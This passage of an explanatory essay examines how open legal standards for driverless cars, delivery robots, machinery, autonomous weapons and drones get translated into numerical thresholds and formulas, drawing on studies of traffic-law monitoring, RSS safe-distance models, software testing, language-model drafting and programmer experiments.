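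The DMV can also act on an open standard of its own. On 17 November 2026 it banned Waymo's cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). The order followed what Waymo called encounters with construction zones on Highway 101, according to *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways* (FOX 11 Los Angeles, 2026). After the incidents, the DMV decided what counted as an "imminent hazard". The phrase does not specify the cause of the danger, so the order could rest equally well on a gap in the cars' instructions or on a failure to detect cones.

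### Delivery robots as pedestrians

Some US states apply existing traffic law to small wheeled delivery robots by treating them as pedestrians. Florida's statute gives a robot on a sidewalk or crosswalk the rights and duties of a pedestrian, except that it must yield to human pedestrians and must not "unreasonably interfere with pedestrians or traffic". Pennsylvania's 2020 law also classes delivery robots as pedestrians and lets them travel at up to 12 mph in pedestrian areas, about four times walking pace.

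The classification settles several questions. For example, a driver who must stop for a person on a crosswalk must also stop for the robot. But legislators left most pavement behaviour to manners. They did not need to specify how close one walker may pass behind another, or who steps aside when a pavement narrows.

The operator is the first to decide, through the robot's software, what counts as unreasonable interference with pedestrians. A police officer may later object, or a court may have to rule on the question if somebody trips. One operator might program its robot to stop whenever a person comes within two metres, while another might let its robot keep rolling at walking pace and steer round people with half a metre to spare. Each operator could claim that its design interferes less. On a narrow pavement, though, the first robot could leave a wheelchair user stuck behind it, and the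 second could frighten somebody who did not hear it coming.

Vehicle regulators have not settled the status of delivery robots either. UN expert groups that reviewed existing vehicle regulations concluded that these robots may need to be considered as a category in future, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Regulatory fitness for Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

### Machinery in the European Union

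EU Regulation 2023/1230 covers machinery, including factory and warehouse robots, and replaces a 2006 directive from 20 January 2027. Its safety requirements cover machines with self-evolving behaviour that operate with some autonomy. Where relevant, manufacturers must adapt these machines to "respond to people adequately and appropriately", for instance through words or gestures, and to communicate what they are about to do in a way operators understand.

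A warehouse robot that meets a worker in an aisle could stop, light a red lamp and wait until she leaves. Another could slow down, announce "passing on your left" and continue. The first is easier to predict, and the second is less likely to block the aisle. The requirement gives no basis for choosing between them, and the better choice may depend on how noisy the warehouse is.

The manufacturer first decides what an open standard requires, through a risk assessment that must also cover foreseeable misuse. Standards bodies can then narrow the choice. If a manufacturer follows a European standard officially recognised for this purpose, its machine is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. Standards work best for dangers that can be measured. The international specification ISO/TS 15066, published in 2016 for robots that work beside people, suggests limits on how hard a robot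 may press on different parts of the body, including 65 newtons for the face and 140 for the hand. A requirement that a robot respond appropriately seems harder to express as a number.

Another clause in the same regulation combines the two kinds of rule. The control system of such a machine must not let it act beyond its "defined task and movement space". The regulation does not set this boundary but requires the manufacturer to do so, and an inspector can then check whether the robot stays inside it. The boundary could enclose a whole warehouse or a single aisle, as long as the risk assessment supports it.

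### Weapons and the law of war

The law of war binds states and the people who fight for them. The US Defense Department's *Law of War Manual* says that the duties this law imposes fall on persons, not on weapons. A commander who launches an autonomous weapon therefore has to judge beforehand whether its attacks will be lawful, even though she may not yet know exactly what it will strike.

The rule of distinction, in Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions, requires fighters to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection "for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". Mistaking a shovel for a rifle is a failure of perception, but a man who does have a rifle may be a fighter or a farmer guarding his sheep, and better images alone will not always show which. The protocol requires that anyone whose status is in doubt be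 treated as a civilian, but it doesn't specify how much doubt is enough, and a program needs a threshold to apply the rule.

The proportionality rule is even more open. The protocol forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated", but civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit. In its 2003 judgment on General Galić, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position could have expected excessive civilian casualties. This test establishes whose viewpoint a court should take but gives no numerical threshold for excessive harm.

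Suppose two armies each build an aircraft that searches a road for military trucks. One army programs it to call off an attack if it detects anyone outside the truck within 100 metres of it. The other has the commander enter, before launch, how many civilian casualties she would accept for each type of target. Both could claim to respect proportionality. The first design gives up some lawful attacks and would still miss people inside a house that its sensors could not see into. The second relies on a judgment the commander made before anyone knew the circumstances of the strike.

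The January 2023 version of the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to be designed to allow commanders and operators "to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate". Senior officials interpret the word when they review a proposed weapon, once before formal development and again before the armed forces field it, though some kinds of system are exempt. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, the United States described the term as deliberately flexible, because the right level differs between weapons, settings and even functions of the same weapon.

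The directive's wording does not require a person to approve each target. A weapon could comply by showing an operator every target and waiting for approval, or by selecting its own targets within an area and time limit the operator has chosen. The directive also requires the weapon to keep to the time frame and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off the engagement or request further input from the operator.

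Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for years under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In 2023 they instructed a group of experts to draft, by consensus, elements of a possible agreement and to report to the convention's review conference in November 2026. The group's 2025 working text referred to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Any agreement that kept this phrase would let each state decide what judgement and control a given context requires. An operator who approves each target and one who sets the area in which a weapon may attack could both claim to exercise control.

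### Flexible wording and fixed limits

An open phrase lets people who disagree adopt the same law. Before Parliament passed the British Act, the Law Commissions consulted on three possible standards: that a driverless car be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer overall than the average driver. According to the Department for Transport, respondents agreed that the cars should be safer than human drivers in general but disagreed on everything else, so the commissions recommended letting a minister choose. States negotiating a treaty face the same difficulty and trust each other less. Canada, China, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States all supported the UN driving regulation, but they might have found it much harder to agree on a table of numbers.

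Flexible wording also lasts longer. A limit based on what cameras could detect in 2026 may soon be too lenient, whereas a regulator can expect more of a car that must be "competent" as the technology improves. Some decisions also have no sensible numerical limit. A fixed ratio of civilian deaths to destroyed trucks would permit some attacks that are plainly excessive and forbid others that are not.

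However, an open phrase gives the manufacturer considerable power to choose a test its own product will pass. The UN treaty makes this more serious because it provides for countries to recognise one another's approvals. If two authorities interpret "competent and careful" differently, a manufacturer has a reason to apply to the more lenient one. Monitoring and shared guidance may narrow the difference, and Britain plans its own authorisation step. According to session reports from GlobalAutoRegs, China's representative told the UN forum that China's national regulation would build on the shared text with additional and more detailed provisions.

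Outsiders can also check a robot against a published fixed limit. The International Committee of the Red Cross has argued since 2021 for some limits of this kind on weapons. It wants states to ban autonomous weapons that target people, and to restrict the rest by type of target, duration, area and scale of use. Under a ban on targeting people, nobody would need to decide whether a man with a rifle is a farmer or a combatant, because the weapon could not lawfully target him in either case. But the ban would also rule out attacks on soldiers that current law allows.

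The UN vehicle forum has itself set a fixed limit for one situation, in which a slower car cuts in front. Under its Regulation 157 of 2020, on automated lane-keeping, the system must avoid a collision if the time left before impact, when the other car enters the lane, exceeds v/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds. Here v is the difference in speed in metres per second, 6 is the braking rate in metres per second squared, and 0.35 allows for a delay before full braking. If the difference is 10 metres per second, the limit is about 1.18 seconds, or a gap of 11.8 metres. The duty also applies only if the other car's sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds. An inspector can test this on a track, and two manufacturers cannot easily disagree about the result. But the formula covers only cars cutting in, and a careful driver who saw the other car drifting towards the line would probably have slowed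 down before any of these times began to count.

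## Translating traffic and aviation rules into formulas

Regulators agreed on every number in the UN's formula for a car that cuts in. Most traffic rules have no official formula, so the people who build or check driverless cars write their own. Engineers call this formalisation, which means rewriting a rule in a logic or formula that a computer can check. The formula shows exactly what its writer had to add to a vague rule, and anyone with traffic recordings can check which drivers would have broken it.

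### From an article of law to a formula

China's road traffic regulations forbid motorway drivers from driving "over or on the dividing line" between lanes. Read literally, this bans changing lanes. *Online legal driving behavior monitoring for self-driving vehicles* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) converts the rule into a form a car can check, using five steps.

The team began by selecting the 25 articles on driving motor vehicles from the 49 in the relevant chapter of the regulations. They split these into 93 smaller clauses, including 23 on speed, 7 on distance, 33 on manoeuvres and 18 on right of way. They worked through six articles in full.

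Next they defined the terms as propositions, which are statements that a computer can evaluate as true or false from measurements. For example, a car is "on the line" when a rectangle drawn around it overlaps the lane marking.

The third step was to choose a time limit, because the article does not specify how long a car may take to cross the line. The team used drone recordings of traffic on four Chinese highways, which included 1,753 complete lane changes. In 99% of them the car was clear of the line within six seconds, so the team made that the limit.

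Then they wrote the formula in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not". G means "always", and F[0,6] means "at some moment in the next six seconds". In a simplified form, the rule becomes:

G (on the line → F[0,6] not on the line)

The formula requires that whenever the car is on the line, it leaves the line within six seconds. The team's own version counts the seconds that have already passed, because a monitor in a moving car has no data about the future.

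Some temporal logics also measure the margin by which a car keeps or breaks a rule. Under a limit of 80 km/h, a car that peaks at 85 km/h breaks the rule by 5 km/h. In *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*, a survey of the field, Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025) point out that such a margin suits rules about keeping a "sufficient" distance.

Finally, Yu and colleagues checked recorded driving against the formulas, treating each vehicle in turn as the one under observation. The lane-line formula flagged 169 of 4,181 cases, or 4%. One vehicle had stayed on the line for about 7.4 seconds. They suspect that curved roads explain many of these cases. If so, the formula needs an exception that the article does not mention. They also installed the monitor in a self-driving commercial vehicle, where a check took about 1.3 milliseconds, so computing time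 is not the obstacle.

### Calculating a safe distance

A "safe distance" cannot be one fixed limit, because the right gap depends on both cars' speeds. A widely used formula comes from Mobileye, a self-driving technology company. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) presents the company's model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), as an interpretation of the legal duty to take "reasonable care". The model is built from five common-sense rules, the first of which is not to hit someone from behind.

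The model assumes a bad case. The front car suddenly brakes at a rate of up to b_max. The rear car takes ρ seconds to respond, and may be accelerating at up to a in the meantime. It then brakes at b_min or harder until it stops. If v is the rear car's speed and v_f the front car's, the smallest safe gap is:

d = vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max)

The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, and the third gives its braking distance. The last term subtracts the front car's braking distance, because the rear car can use that stretch of road too. If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.

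Suppose both cars are doing 30 metres per second (108 km/h), with ρ = 1 second, a = 3 and b_max = 8 metres per second squared. If we assume the rear car will brake at 4 metres per second squared or more, the gap must be 30 + 1.5 + 136.1 − 56.3, or about 111 metres. If we assume at least 6, the third term falls to 90.8 and the gap to 66 metres. The two-second gap that many drivers learn would be 60 metres. Depending on the braking assumed, the legal phrase therefore requires either roughly the two-second gap or nearly twice that distance.

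Yu and colleagues used the same formula with values from earlier studies, including a response time of 0.458 seconds and minimum braking of just over 2.1 metres per second squared. With these values, the formula requires about 180 metres at 30 metres per second.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car following these rules never hits the car in front, provided that the front car does not reverse or brake harder than b_max. Their proof takes each dangerous moment in turn. Whenever the gap becomes too small, the rear car must respond, and the definition of the gap guarantees that it still has room to do so. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to confirm that no collisions occur, and then turned the model into executable code in a way that preserves the proof. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes the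 aim as breaking safety down into concrete, checkable conditions.

The values in the formula cannot be settled by proof, though. A car cannot determine how hard the car ahead can brake. A very high b_max guards against unexpectedly hard braking, but in the extreme case the formula treats every car in front as if it were standing still. In the example with weaker rear braking, that would mean a gap of 168 metres, which would leave room for few cars on a busy motorway. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) calls RSS's line between assertive and aggressive driving social, because it depends on what a particular society accepts. The Mobileye team wants regulators to set the values, which would give other road users published numbers of the kind Prakken hoped for.

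The need for a proof also affects what the rule includes. A considerate driver might speed up a little when somebody approaches fast from behind. RSS doesn't require this, although it is arguably part of reasonable care. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues explain that if it did, a car might have to speed up for the vehicle behind while braking for the one in front. Their method works out the right response to each neighbour separately, which is quick and makes the proof possible, but it can't resolve such a contradiction.

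### Thresholds copied from drivers

Physics is less useful for defining words such as "impede" and "interfere". In China, drivers may change lanes only if they do not impede vehicles in the lane they are joining, and drivers turning at a junction must not interfere with those going straight. Yu and colleagues used recorded traffic to define these words, following two principles. A manoeuvre must leave enough room to avoid a collision ("No Crashes") and must not make another vehicle brake or swerve noticeably ("No Changes"). They counted braking harder than 0.7 metres per second squared as noticeable, a figure they took from a UN regulation on brake lights.

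The vehicle behind clearly reacted in 33 of the 767 lane changes that were clean enough to analyse. No single distance separated these 33 from the rest, because some drivers braked early and others did not brake at all. The team chose a minimum distance that depends on the difference in speed. It is 13.6 metres when both vehicles travel at the same speed, and about 31 metres when the one behind is 5 metres per second faster.

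This limit missed 8 disturbances and wrongly flagged 160 lane changes, so roughly six out of seven flagged drivers had disturbed nobody. That is a poor result for a tool meant to support enforcement, for which the team wanted few false alarms. The threshold for left turns produced fewer of them. It requires a gap of at least 3.4 seconds between the two vehicles reaching the point where their paths cross, and it led to 9 false alarms and 42 misses in 341 cases.

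The monitor then went through all the recordings, including others from junctions in four Chinese cities.

| Rule | Source of the threshold | Cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway speed | Law or road sign | 18,017 of 18,953 (95%) |
| Following distance | Law (50 metres) | 15,423 of 18,261 (84%) |
| Changing lanes without impeding others | Recorded traffic | 718 of 3,729 (19%) |
| Traffic lights | Law | 1,288 of 12,994 (10%) |
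| Driving on the lane line | Recorded traffic | 169 of 4,181 (4%) |
| Turning without interfering | Recorded traffic | 101 of 5,467 (2%) |

The first two rows mostly reflect congestion. Chinese motorways have minimum speeds, and a driver in a slow queue cannot avoid breaking them. One vehicle was doing 55.5 km/h in a lane with a minimum of 100, and was 19.7 metres behind the vehicle ahead instead of the required 50. The rules were clear and the monitor applied them correctly, but the rules suit free-flowing traffic. A driverless car programmed to obey them could not have done so in that queue.

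One objection to copying thresholds from human driving is that it makes common violations lawful. The table partly supports this. The six-second limit flagged few drivers because the team had used the same recordings to choose a limit that nearly everyone would meet. The low figure therefore isn't evidence that Chinese drivers respect the rule. If the team had set the following distance the same way, a gap far below 50 metres would have become lawful.

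The objection is weaker where the law gives no number, as with the distance at which a lane change starts to impede someone. That distance surely depends in part on what other drivers are used to. The "No Changes" principle also does more than copy common behaviour, since the resulting limit flagged almost a fifth of lane changes. But it can detect only the disturbances that people react to. Yu and colleagues observed that some drivers took no precautions even when a turning car left very little time. If drivers in one city have got used to others pushing in and no longer brake, the method will find less interference there than in a city where drivers still brake, even if the cars come equally close.

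A threshold taken purely from a safety model would instead be too strict. Most of the lane changes the team analysed left less than the RSS distance, yet few disturbed anyone. Yu and colleagues argue that it's hard to persuade people that they have broken the law when most drivers do the same. This is a good reason to use a lenient threshold when deciding whom to fine, but not to design a robot to drive right up to it. A developer could use a stricter threshold to plan the car's movements, and the team considers model-based thresholds suitable for this. For enforcement, the team wants government agencies and other interested groups to agree on the final values.

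### "Well clear" in the air

Aviation has already translated one vague phrase into numbers. Under US flight rules, a pilot who has to give way may not pass over, under or ahead of the other aircraft "unless well clear". Pilots judge this by eye, but a drone has nobody on board to do that, so the system that detects other aircraft needs a numerical definition.

RTCA, a US standards body for aviation electronics, published a set for larger drones in 2017, in its standard DO-365. In the main definition, a drone is no longer well clear if three conditions hold at once. The two aircraft are within 450 feet of each other vertically, they are on course to pass within 4,000 feet horizontally, and at most 35 seconds remain on a modified countdown to their closest approach. For aircraft that are converging and more than 4,000 feet apart, the countdown is:

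τ = (r² − D²)/(r × c)

Here r is the horizontal distance in feet, c is the closing speed in feet per second, and D is 4,000 feet. The countdown reaches zero at 4,000 feet, so even a slowly converging aircraft will trigger it before coming any closer.

Two aircraft approaching head-on at a combined 250 knots reach the 35-second threshold when they are about 15,800 feet (2.6 nautical miles) apart. At a combined 100 knots, they reach it at about 7,900 feet. A sensible pilot would also leave more room for faster traffic.

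In 2014 a US government research panel had recommended a higher vertical threshold, 700 feet. But aircraft following air traffic rules routinely pass each other 500 feet apart vertically, and a drone with a 700-foot threshold would have treated them as too close. The standard's 450-foot threshold avoids this problem. In this case engineers adjusted a number to fit existing practice without legalising a violation, because the 500-foot spacing was already official.

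"Well clear" still means different things for different aircraft. A later ASTM standard for small drones sets it at 2,000 feet horizontally and 250 feet vertically, with no countdown. Pilots on board continue to apply the original wording.

### Testing driving software against the law

Few traffic rules have official numbers like these, but unofficial formulas can still expose faults in driving software. Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2022) tested two versions of Apollo, the driving system of the Chinese company Baidu, against formalised Chinese traffic law in *LawBreaker*. They counted 60 relevant rules and could write 57 of them as formulas. The other three, including a duty to obey ferry staff, were too vague. Their simulator could test only 24, partly because its maps lacked features such as railway crossings.

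The test program searches for scenes in which Apollo breaks the law. It runs Apollo in simulated scenes, measures how close the car comes to breaking a rule, and keeps the scenes in which it comes closest. It then alters and recombines those scenes, for example by changing the weather or the speed of another vehicle, and runs the test again.

Apollo broke 14 of the 24 rules. 173 of the tests also involved an accident, 77 with Apollo 5.0 and 96 with Apollo 6.0. The newer version drove more aggressively, which Sun and colleagues attribute to its use of a learned model in place of conventional programming. The search is designed to find violations, so these figures are not rates for everyday driving. Still, violations were not especially hard to find. The formulas allow for 82 different violations, and at a T-junction with Apollo 6.0, an average run of the search found 25 of them, while randomly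 generated scenes produced about 21.

The team gave Apollo the true positions of surrounding objects instead of simulated camera images, so it could not fail to detect them. In some of the remaining failures, Apollo broke clear rules. In one test, the light turned yellow as the car reached the stop line. The car hesitated, then crossed on red. In others, it drove fast through heavy rain or fog, despite a rule requiring lower speeds.

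Other violations depend on how the team wrote the formula. Apollo sometimes stood still at a green light, which Sun and colleagues count as breaking Article 38 on traffic lights. The article only says that vehicles "are allowed to pass" on green. The total of 14 therefore includes both clear violations and behaviour that another expert might consider lawful. The accident figures also need care, because Sun and colleagues linked a crash to a broken rule if both occurred in the same run, which does not prove that one caused the other.

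### One article, two formulas

*LawBreaker* formalises the green-light rule as a duty to move, although the rule itself only gives permission. If a car is close to the stop line and nobody ahead has priority, it must be moving at more than 0.5 km/h within two time steps. *No driver, No Regulation?* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the monitoring work, formalised the same article of the traffic law and concluded that only red and yellow lights restrict a car's passage. A driverless car that is slow to move off at a green light therefore breaks the law under the first formula but not the second.

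Both readings of Article 38 are defensible. A car that doesn't move holds up the traffic behind it, but the article doesn't explicitly forbid this. The teams also had different purposes. Sun and colleagues wanted to find software faults, and a demanding formula helps with that, while the other team wanted its monitor to provide evidence of violations.

The monitoring team also changed its formulas between 2022 and 2024, although the law and the highway recordings stayed the same. For a lane change, the minimum time to collision with the car in front fell from 2.3 seconds to 1.8. The braking needed to count as a reaction from the car behind rose from 0.35 to 0.7 metres per second squared. The minimum distance to that car changed from a fixed 14 metres to the limit that varies with speed.

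These changes can change whether a manoeuvre is lawful. Suppose a driver moves into a lane 20 metres ahead of a car that is travelling 5 metres per second faster. Under the 2022 formula this is lawful, because the gap is more than 14 metres and the car behind would need four seconds to close it. Under the 2024 formula the driver should have left about 31 metres, so the same manoeuvre is a violation.

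The earlier version also required cars to follow a theoretical best path through a junction, a line that existed only in the formula. The monitor found many violations of this rule, which Yu and colleagues attributed to having defined the path as an exact arc with no tolerance.

This evidence shows that competent people reach different formulas, but not how often, because none of it comes from a controlled experiment in which several experts formalised the same article for the same purpose. Vague wording isn't the only cause of the differences, since programmers who turned ordinary speed limits into software also produced differing programs.

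### Ranking rules that conflict

Suppose a delivery van has broken down on a narrow street with a solid centre line, and a cyclist is passing it. A driverless car behind them has formulas that require it to avoid collisions, to leave cyclists 1.5 metres, not to cross the solid line and not to block traffic. If every formula is absolute, the car can't lawfully move forward, and it can't lawfully stay where it is because it is blocking the street.

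One solution is to give each violation a penalty and choose the plan with the lowest total. A developer might assign 10 points for crossing the line, 15 for passing too close to the cyclist and 1 for each second of delay. If oncoming traffic keeps the other lane full, then after about 15 seconds the car does better by squeezing past the cyclist. Asimov's robot Speedy had laws that could outweigh one another in much the same way.

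Ranking the rules prevents this kind of trade. Manas and colleagues describe "rulebooks", which put rules in order of importance so that a car breaks a less important rule only to satisfy a more important one. In the example, the order might be avoiding collisions, leaving the cyclist enough space, limiting delay, and staying behind the solid line. The car compares its options on the first rule and considers the next rule only if the options are equally good on the first. While the oncoming lane is full, the car waits, however long the delay, because moving would mean risking a collision or crowding the cyclist. Once the lane is free, it crosses the line to end the delay.

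A related method, TORQ, groups rules of equal importance and ranks the groups. Any two rules can then be compared, and the planner relaxes the least important ones first.

Strict ranking makes the exact thresholds matter more. If keeping 1.5 metres from a cyclist ranks above staying behind the solid line, a car that could pass at 1.49 metres without crossing the line must still cross it to gain one centimetre. Dutch traffic law settles much of the order among its own rules, as Prakken found, but the developer has to choose the rest. If a company ranked staying behind the solid line above avoiding delay, its car would wait behind the van until the van was moved.

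### Language models as drafters

Formalising an entire traffic code by hand is slow, and Manas and colleagues note that researchers often start with a subset, such as the rules for motorways. Language models could speed this up if their drafts were reliable. In *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, to translate 20 traffic rules into Prolog, a programming language based on logical rules. The traffic rules came from German court decisions on what drivers may do at a solid white line, and the researchers kept the courts' wording, including the vague parts.

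They compared three methods on 20 rules. Given 19 worked examples, the model translated 12 rules correctly (60%) directly from their ordinary wording. When somebody had first rewritten the rules in a restricted, more logical form of English, it translated 11 correctly (55%). The third method gave no examples, but a long prompt took the model through four stages: identifying who does what and under which conditions, describing the whole traffic scene, writing the logic, and setting everything out with a short explanation. With this method, it translated 15 correctly (75%).

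The best method got three more rules right than direct translation, but the test covered only 20 rules about one road marking, so the difference could be chance. Newer models may do better than GPT-4.1. The best method still got a quarter of the rules wrong, which is far too many for a car to follow the formulas without someone checking them first.

The four-stage prompt includes an instruction to add background facts that the rule leaves out. One rule says that a driver on a road with a solid white line must not use the oncoming lane to overtake. One fact the model added is that such a line separates traffic going in opposite directions. This is right for that rule, but German roads also have solid white lines along their edges, so the fact could be wrong if an engineer reused it for another rule.

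At least the addition is written down, so a lawyer can read and correct it before any car relies on it. Manas and colleagues describe an experimental system without that safeguard, in which a language model interprets the relevant law while the car is driving, for example when it meets a school bus with flashing lights. Zin and colleagues designed their method to work without human help, but their error rates are a reason to keep a person in the process, as an earlier tool, TR2MTL, does.

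A reviewer would also have to check the vocabulary, because the researchers gave the model 60 standard terms but allowed it to invent others. If a draft forbids "crossing" a line but the car's software only reports "driving over" one, the rule will never apply, and no error message will appear. The researchers leave checking new terms to future work.

Testing a draft formula on recorded traffic, as Yu and colleagues did with their hand-written formulas, would catch some mistakes. A formula that flags almost every driver is worth rechecking. But their speed rule flagged 95% of cases even though it was written correctly, so a high count doesn't show whether the translation is wrong or hardly anyone can keep the rule.

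## Experiments in which people interpret rules for machines

The teams that turned Chinese traffic law into formulas disagreed, but they also wanted the formulas for different purposes. In an experiment, researchers can give many people the same rule and data and compare what they write.

### Fifty-two programs for one commute

Lisa Shay, John Nelson and Gregory Conti of West Point, the US military academy, and the law professor Woodrow Hartzog tested how programmers interpret one of the simplest traffic rules, the speed limit. *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* presented the experiment in 2013 and later became a chapter of the book *Robot Law*. The team took the speed record of a Toyota Prius from an hour-long commute and prepared a matching set of speed limits by hand. Fifty-two programmers, working separately, each wrote a program that compared the two and issued mock tickets. The results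 ranged from no tickets at all to a ticket for every sensor reading above the limit, according to *Strict-ish liability?*, a post on Oxford University's Practical Ethics blog.

In one experiment, third-year computer science students had two weeks to write programs that enforced a law. Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) reports that one group had to implement "the letter of the law" and another its intent. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) explains that the first approach meant punishing every violation, while the second meant tolerating minor ones. A third group worked from a detailed written specification that a computer scientist and a lawyer had checked. This group also heard the specification explained aloud.

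The researchers created some of the spread by giving the groups different instructions, so the range from none to one per reading does not show how much programmers with identical instructions would differ. But even "the letter of the law" leaves a programmer with several choices to make.

Suppose a car records its speed once a second on a road with a 30 mph limit. It does 33 mph for two minutes, drops to 30 for five seconds, and then does 38 for half a minute. Here are five programs that a reasonable person might write:

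| The program issues a ticket for | Tickets |
|---|---|
| Every reading above 30 mph | 150 |
| Every unbroken stretch above 30 mph | 2 |
| Every unbroken stretch above 35 mph | 1 (for the half-minute at 38) |
| Every stretch above 30 mph that lasts at least a minute | 1 (for the two minutes at 33) |
| Every unbroken stretch above 40 mph | 0 |

Two of these programs each issue one ticket, but for different stretches of driving, so ticket counts can understate the disagreement.

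A speed limit sets a maximum speed but does not define what counts as a single offence. Police practice made that definition unnecessary, because an officer with a speed gun takes a reading and decides whether to act on it. Ars Technica notes that most officers let drivers go 5 to 10 mph over the limit. A continuous record removes the officer's decision. Shay and colleagues point out that the programmers had to decide whether consecutive readings made up one offence or many, and whether a longer offence was worse.

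Tolerance also matters because the Prius sometimes exceeded the limit on hills even though the driver had set the cruise control exactly to it. A program with no tolerance would fine a driver who was trying to comply. *The letter versus the spirit of the law*, a study of how lay people judge culpability, defines the letter of the law as its literal meaning, and by that definition the driver has still broken it.

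Tolerance can also be a deliberate policy. Red-light cameras often give drivers a grace period of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds, as Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015) mention in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*. *Inside Baseball* (2026), a study of the automated system for calling balls and strikes, likewise identifies a deliberate gap between a clear rule and how the technology enforces it. The people in charge chose the gap in such cases, but in the speeding experiment students with no legal training often had to choose it themselves.

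The experiment is limited as evidence about robots in an important way, because the programs judged driving and did not control a car. A program that issues tickets evaluates a finished record, while an autonomous car has to set its speed before it can measure the effect of the next hill. If the developer allows no reading above 30 mph, the car may have to aim for 28 and hold up the traffic behind it, as the slow Google car did. If the developer lets the car reach 31, it avoids the queue, but the software then permits a small violation. The students did not face this trade-off because their programs could not cause a queue.

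What counts as one offence hardly affects how a car plans its route down a street, but it does affect later measurements of how lawfully the car drove. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act sets a standard of an "acceptably low risk" of committing a traffic infraction. The short drive in the table contains 150 infractions by one count and none by another, so the minister will have to define what counts as one infraction as well as what rate is acceptable.

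### A bankruptcy statute as software

The students in the speeding experiment had no training in law. In *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) tested whether including someone with legal training would solve the problem, using a short passage from the US Bankruptcy Code. Nine of their fifteen teams consisted of one or two computer scientists. The other six paired a computer scientist with a second- or third-year law student. Each team had up to five hours to build a web page that asks people about their debts and predicts whether the passage applies to them.

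The passage lists debts that a person still owes after going bankrupt. They include debts from fraud, child support and student loans, although a student loan can be cancelled if repaying it would cause "undue hardship". Escher and colleagues chose the passage because it has a clear part and a vague part.

Its structure is the clear part, since courts agree that each kind of debt has to be considered separately. Somebody who owes both child support and a student loan therefore needs advice about both. Only two of the fifteen tools, one by a pair of computer scientists and the other by a mixed team, gave correct and complete advice on all three kinds of debt. Several teams concluded that a fraudster could escape his debts by taking out a student loan. One pair remarked that this did not seem right but kept to their reading of the text. Other tools stopped asking questions once a user reported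 owing child support, so a user who also had a student loan would never have learned about relief for it.

These are mistakes about a settled rule, and a bankruptcy lawyer reading the same passage would not have had to guess. Vague wording is therefore not always the cause when software and law disagree.

The term "undue hardship" is underspecified in real law. Most US appeal courts require the debtor to prove that she cannot maintain a minimal standard of living while repaying, that this is likely to last, and that she has tried in good faith to repay. Two use a more lenient test based on all the relevant circumstances.

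None of the teams made up only of computer scientists recognised "undue hardship" as legally ambiguous. Six copied the phrase into a question and left users to decide whether their hardship was undue. Three of those six had read about the stricter test online but left it out. Two teams borrowed a definition from disability law, where the phrase concerns employers. One tool did not mention hardship, so it treated every student loan as impossible to cancel.

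All six law students saw the difficulty. One refused to let software settle it and had the tool send users to a lawyer. The other five teams made the courts' tests more definite, which also made them stricter. Many of the law students replaced "minimal standard of living" with the federal poverty line, an income of about $30,000 for a household of four. One team asked users whether they would be unable to afford food, water or minimal basic necessities. Judges have been more generous, cancelling the loans of people above the poverty line and accepting that a debtor may spend a little on recreation, such as keeping a pet.

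Suppose a family of four lives on $32,000 a year and cannot pay both the rent and a student loan. A tool that uses the poverty line and the tool that leaves hardship out would both advise them that the loan would not be cancelled. A tool that repeats the statute would give an answer that matched the family's own opinion of their hardship. The remaining mixed team's tool would advise them to see a lawyer, who might well find them a judge willing to cancel the loan.

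The law students narrowed the test because they believed that software needs sharp categories. One of them said of the original wording that "we won't be able to code it". Theory predicts that open standards will be converted into bright-line rules for conventional software, and the students did this, preferring a strict line that was easy to write over a fairer one that was not. A robot developer might similarly implement "unreasonably interfere with pedestrians" by making the robot stop for anyone within two metres, though this is only an inference from lawyers writing about debt. When Yu and colleagues took their thresholds from recorded traffic, the resulting limits were mostly lenient, so whether limits are strict or lenient probably depends on where the numbers come from.

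Adding a lawyer did not noticeably reduce the structural errors. One of six mixed teams got the structure right, compared with one of nine teams without a lawyer, and the groups are too small to draw a conclusion from that difference. In the recorded sessions, the law students usually understood the statute, but their correct reading could get lost in the outline of questions they wrote for their partners to program. Some outlines did not specify whether the tool should stop or continue after a "yes", and some never covered a user with several kinds of debt. Because these outlines were themselves underspecified, the programmers had to guess, and they were less able than a lawyer to fill the gaps.

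Testing seldom caught this. In half of the mixed teams, the law student took no part in testing, and one law student accepted his partner's assurance that an error had gone away after the partner reran the program with different answers. In the mixed team that succeeded, by contrast, the law student read court decisions aloud, asked what each program file did, and eventually wrote instructions almost in the form of code. The successful pair of computer scientists got the rule right because one of them looked up the statute and talked the other out of a wrong reading.

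Escher and colleagues warn against applying their results to companies with large budgets and long schedules. A driverless-car developer has years to do the work, employs professional engineers and lawyers, and can watch its cars on the road. It also has to translate far more than one paragraph of law.

### Who should check the translation

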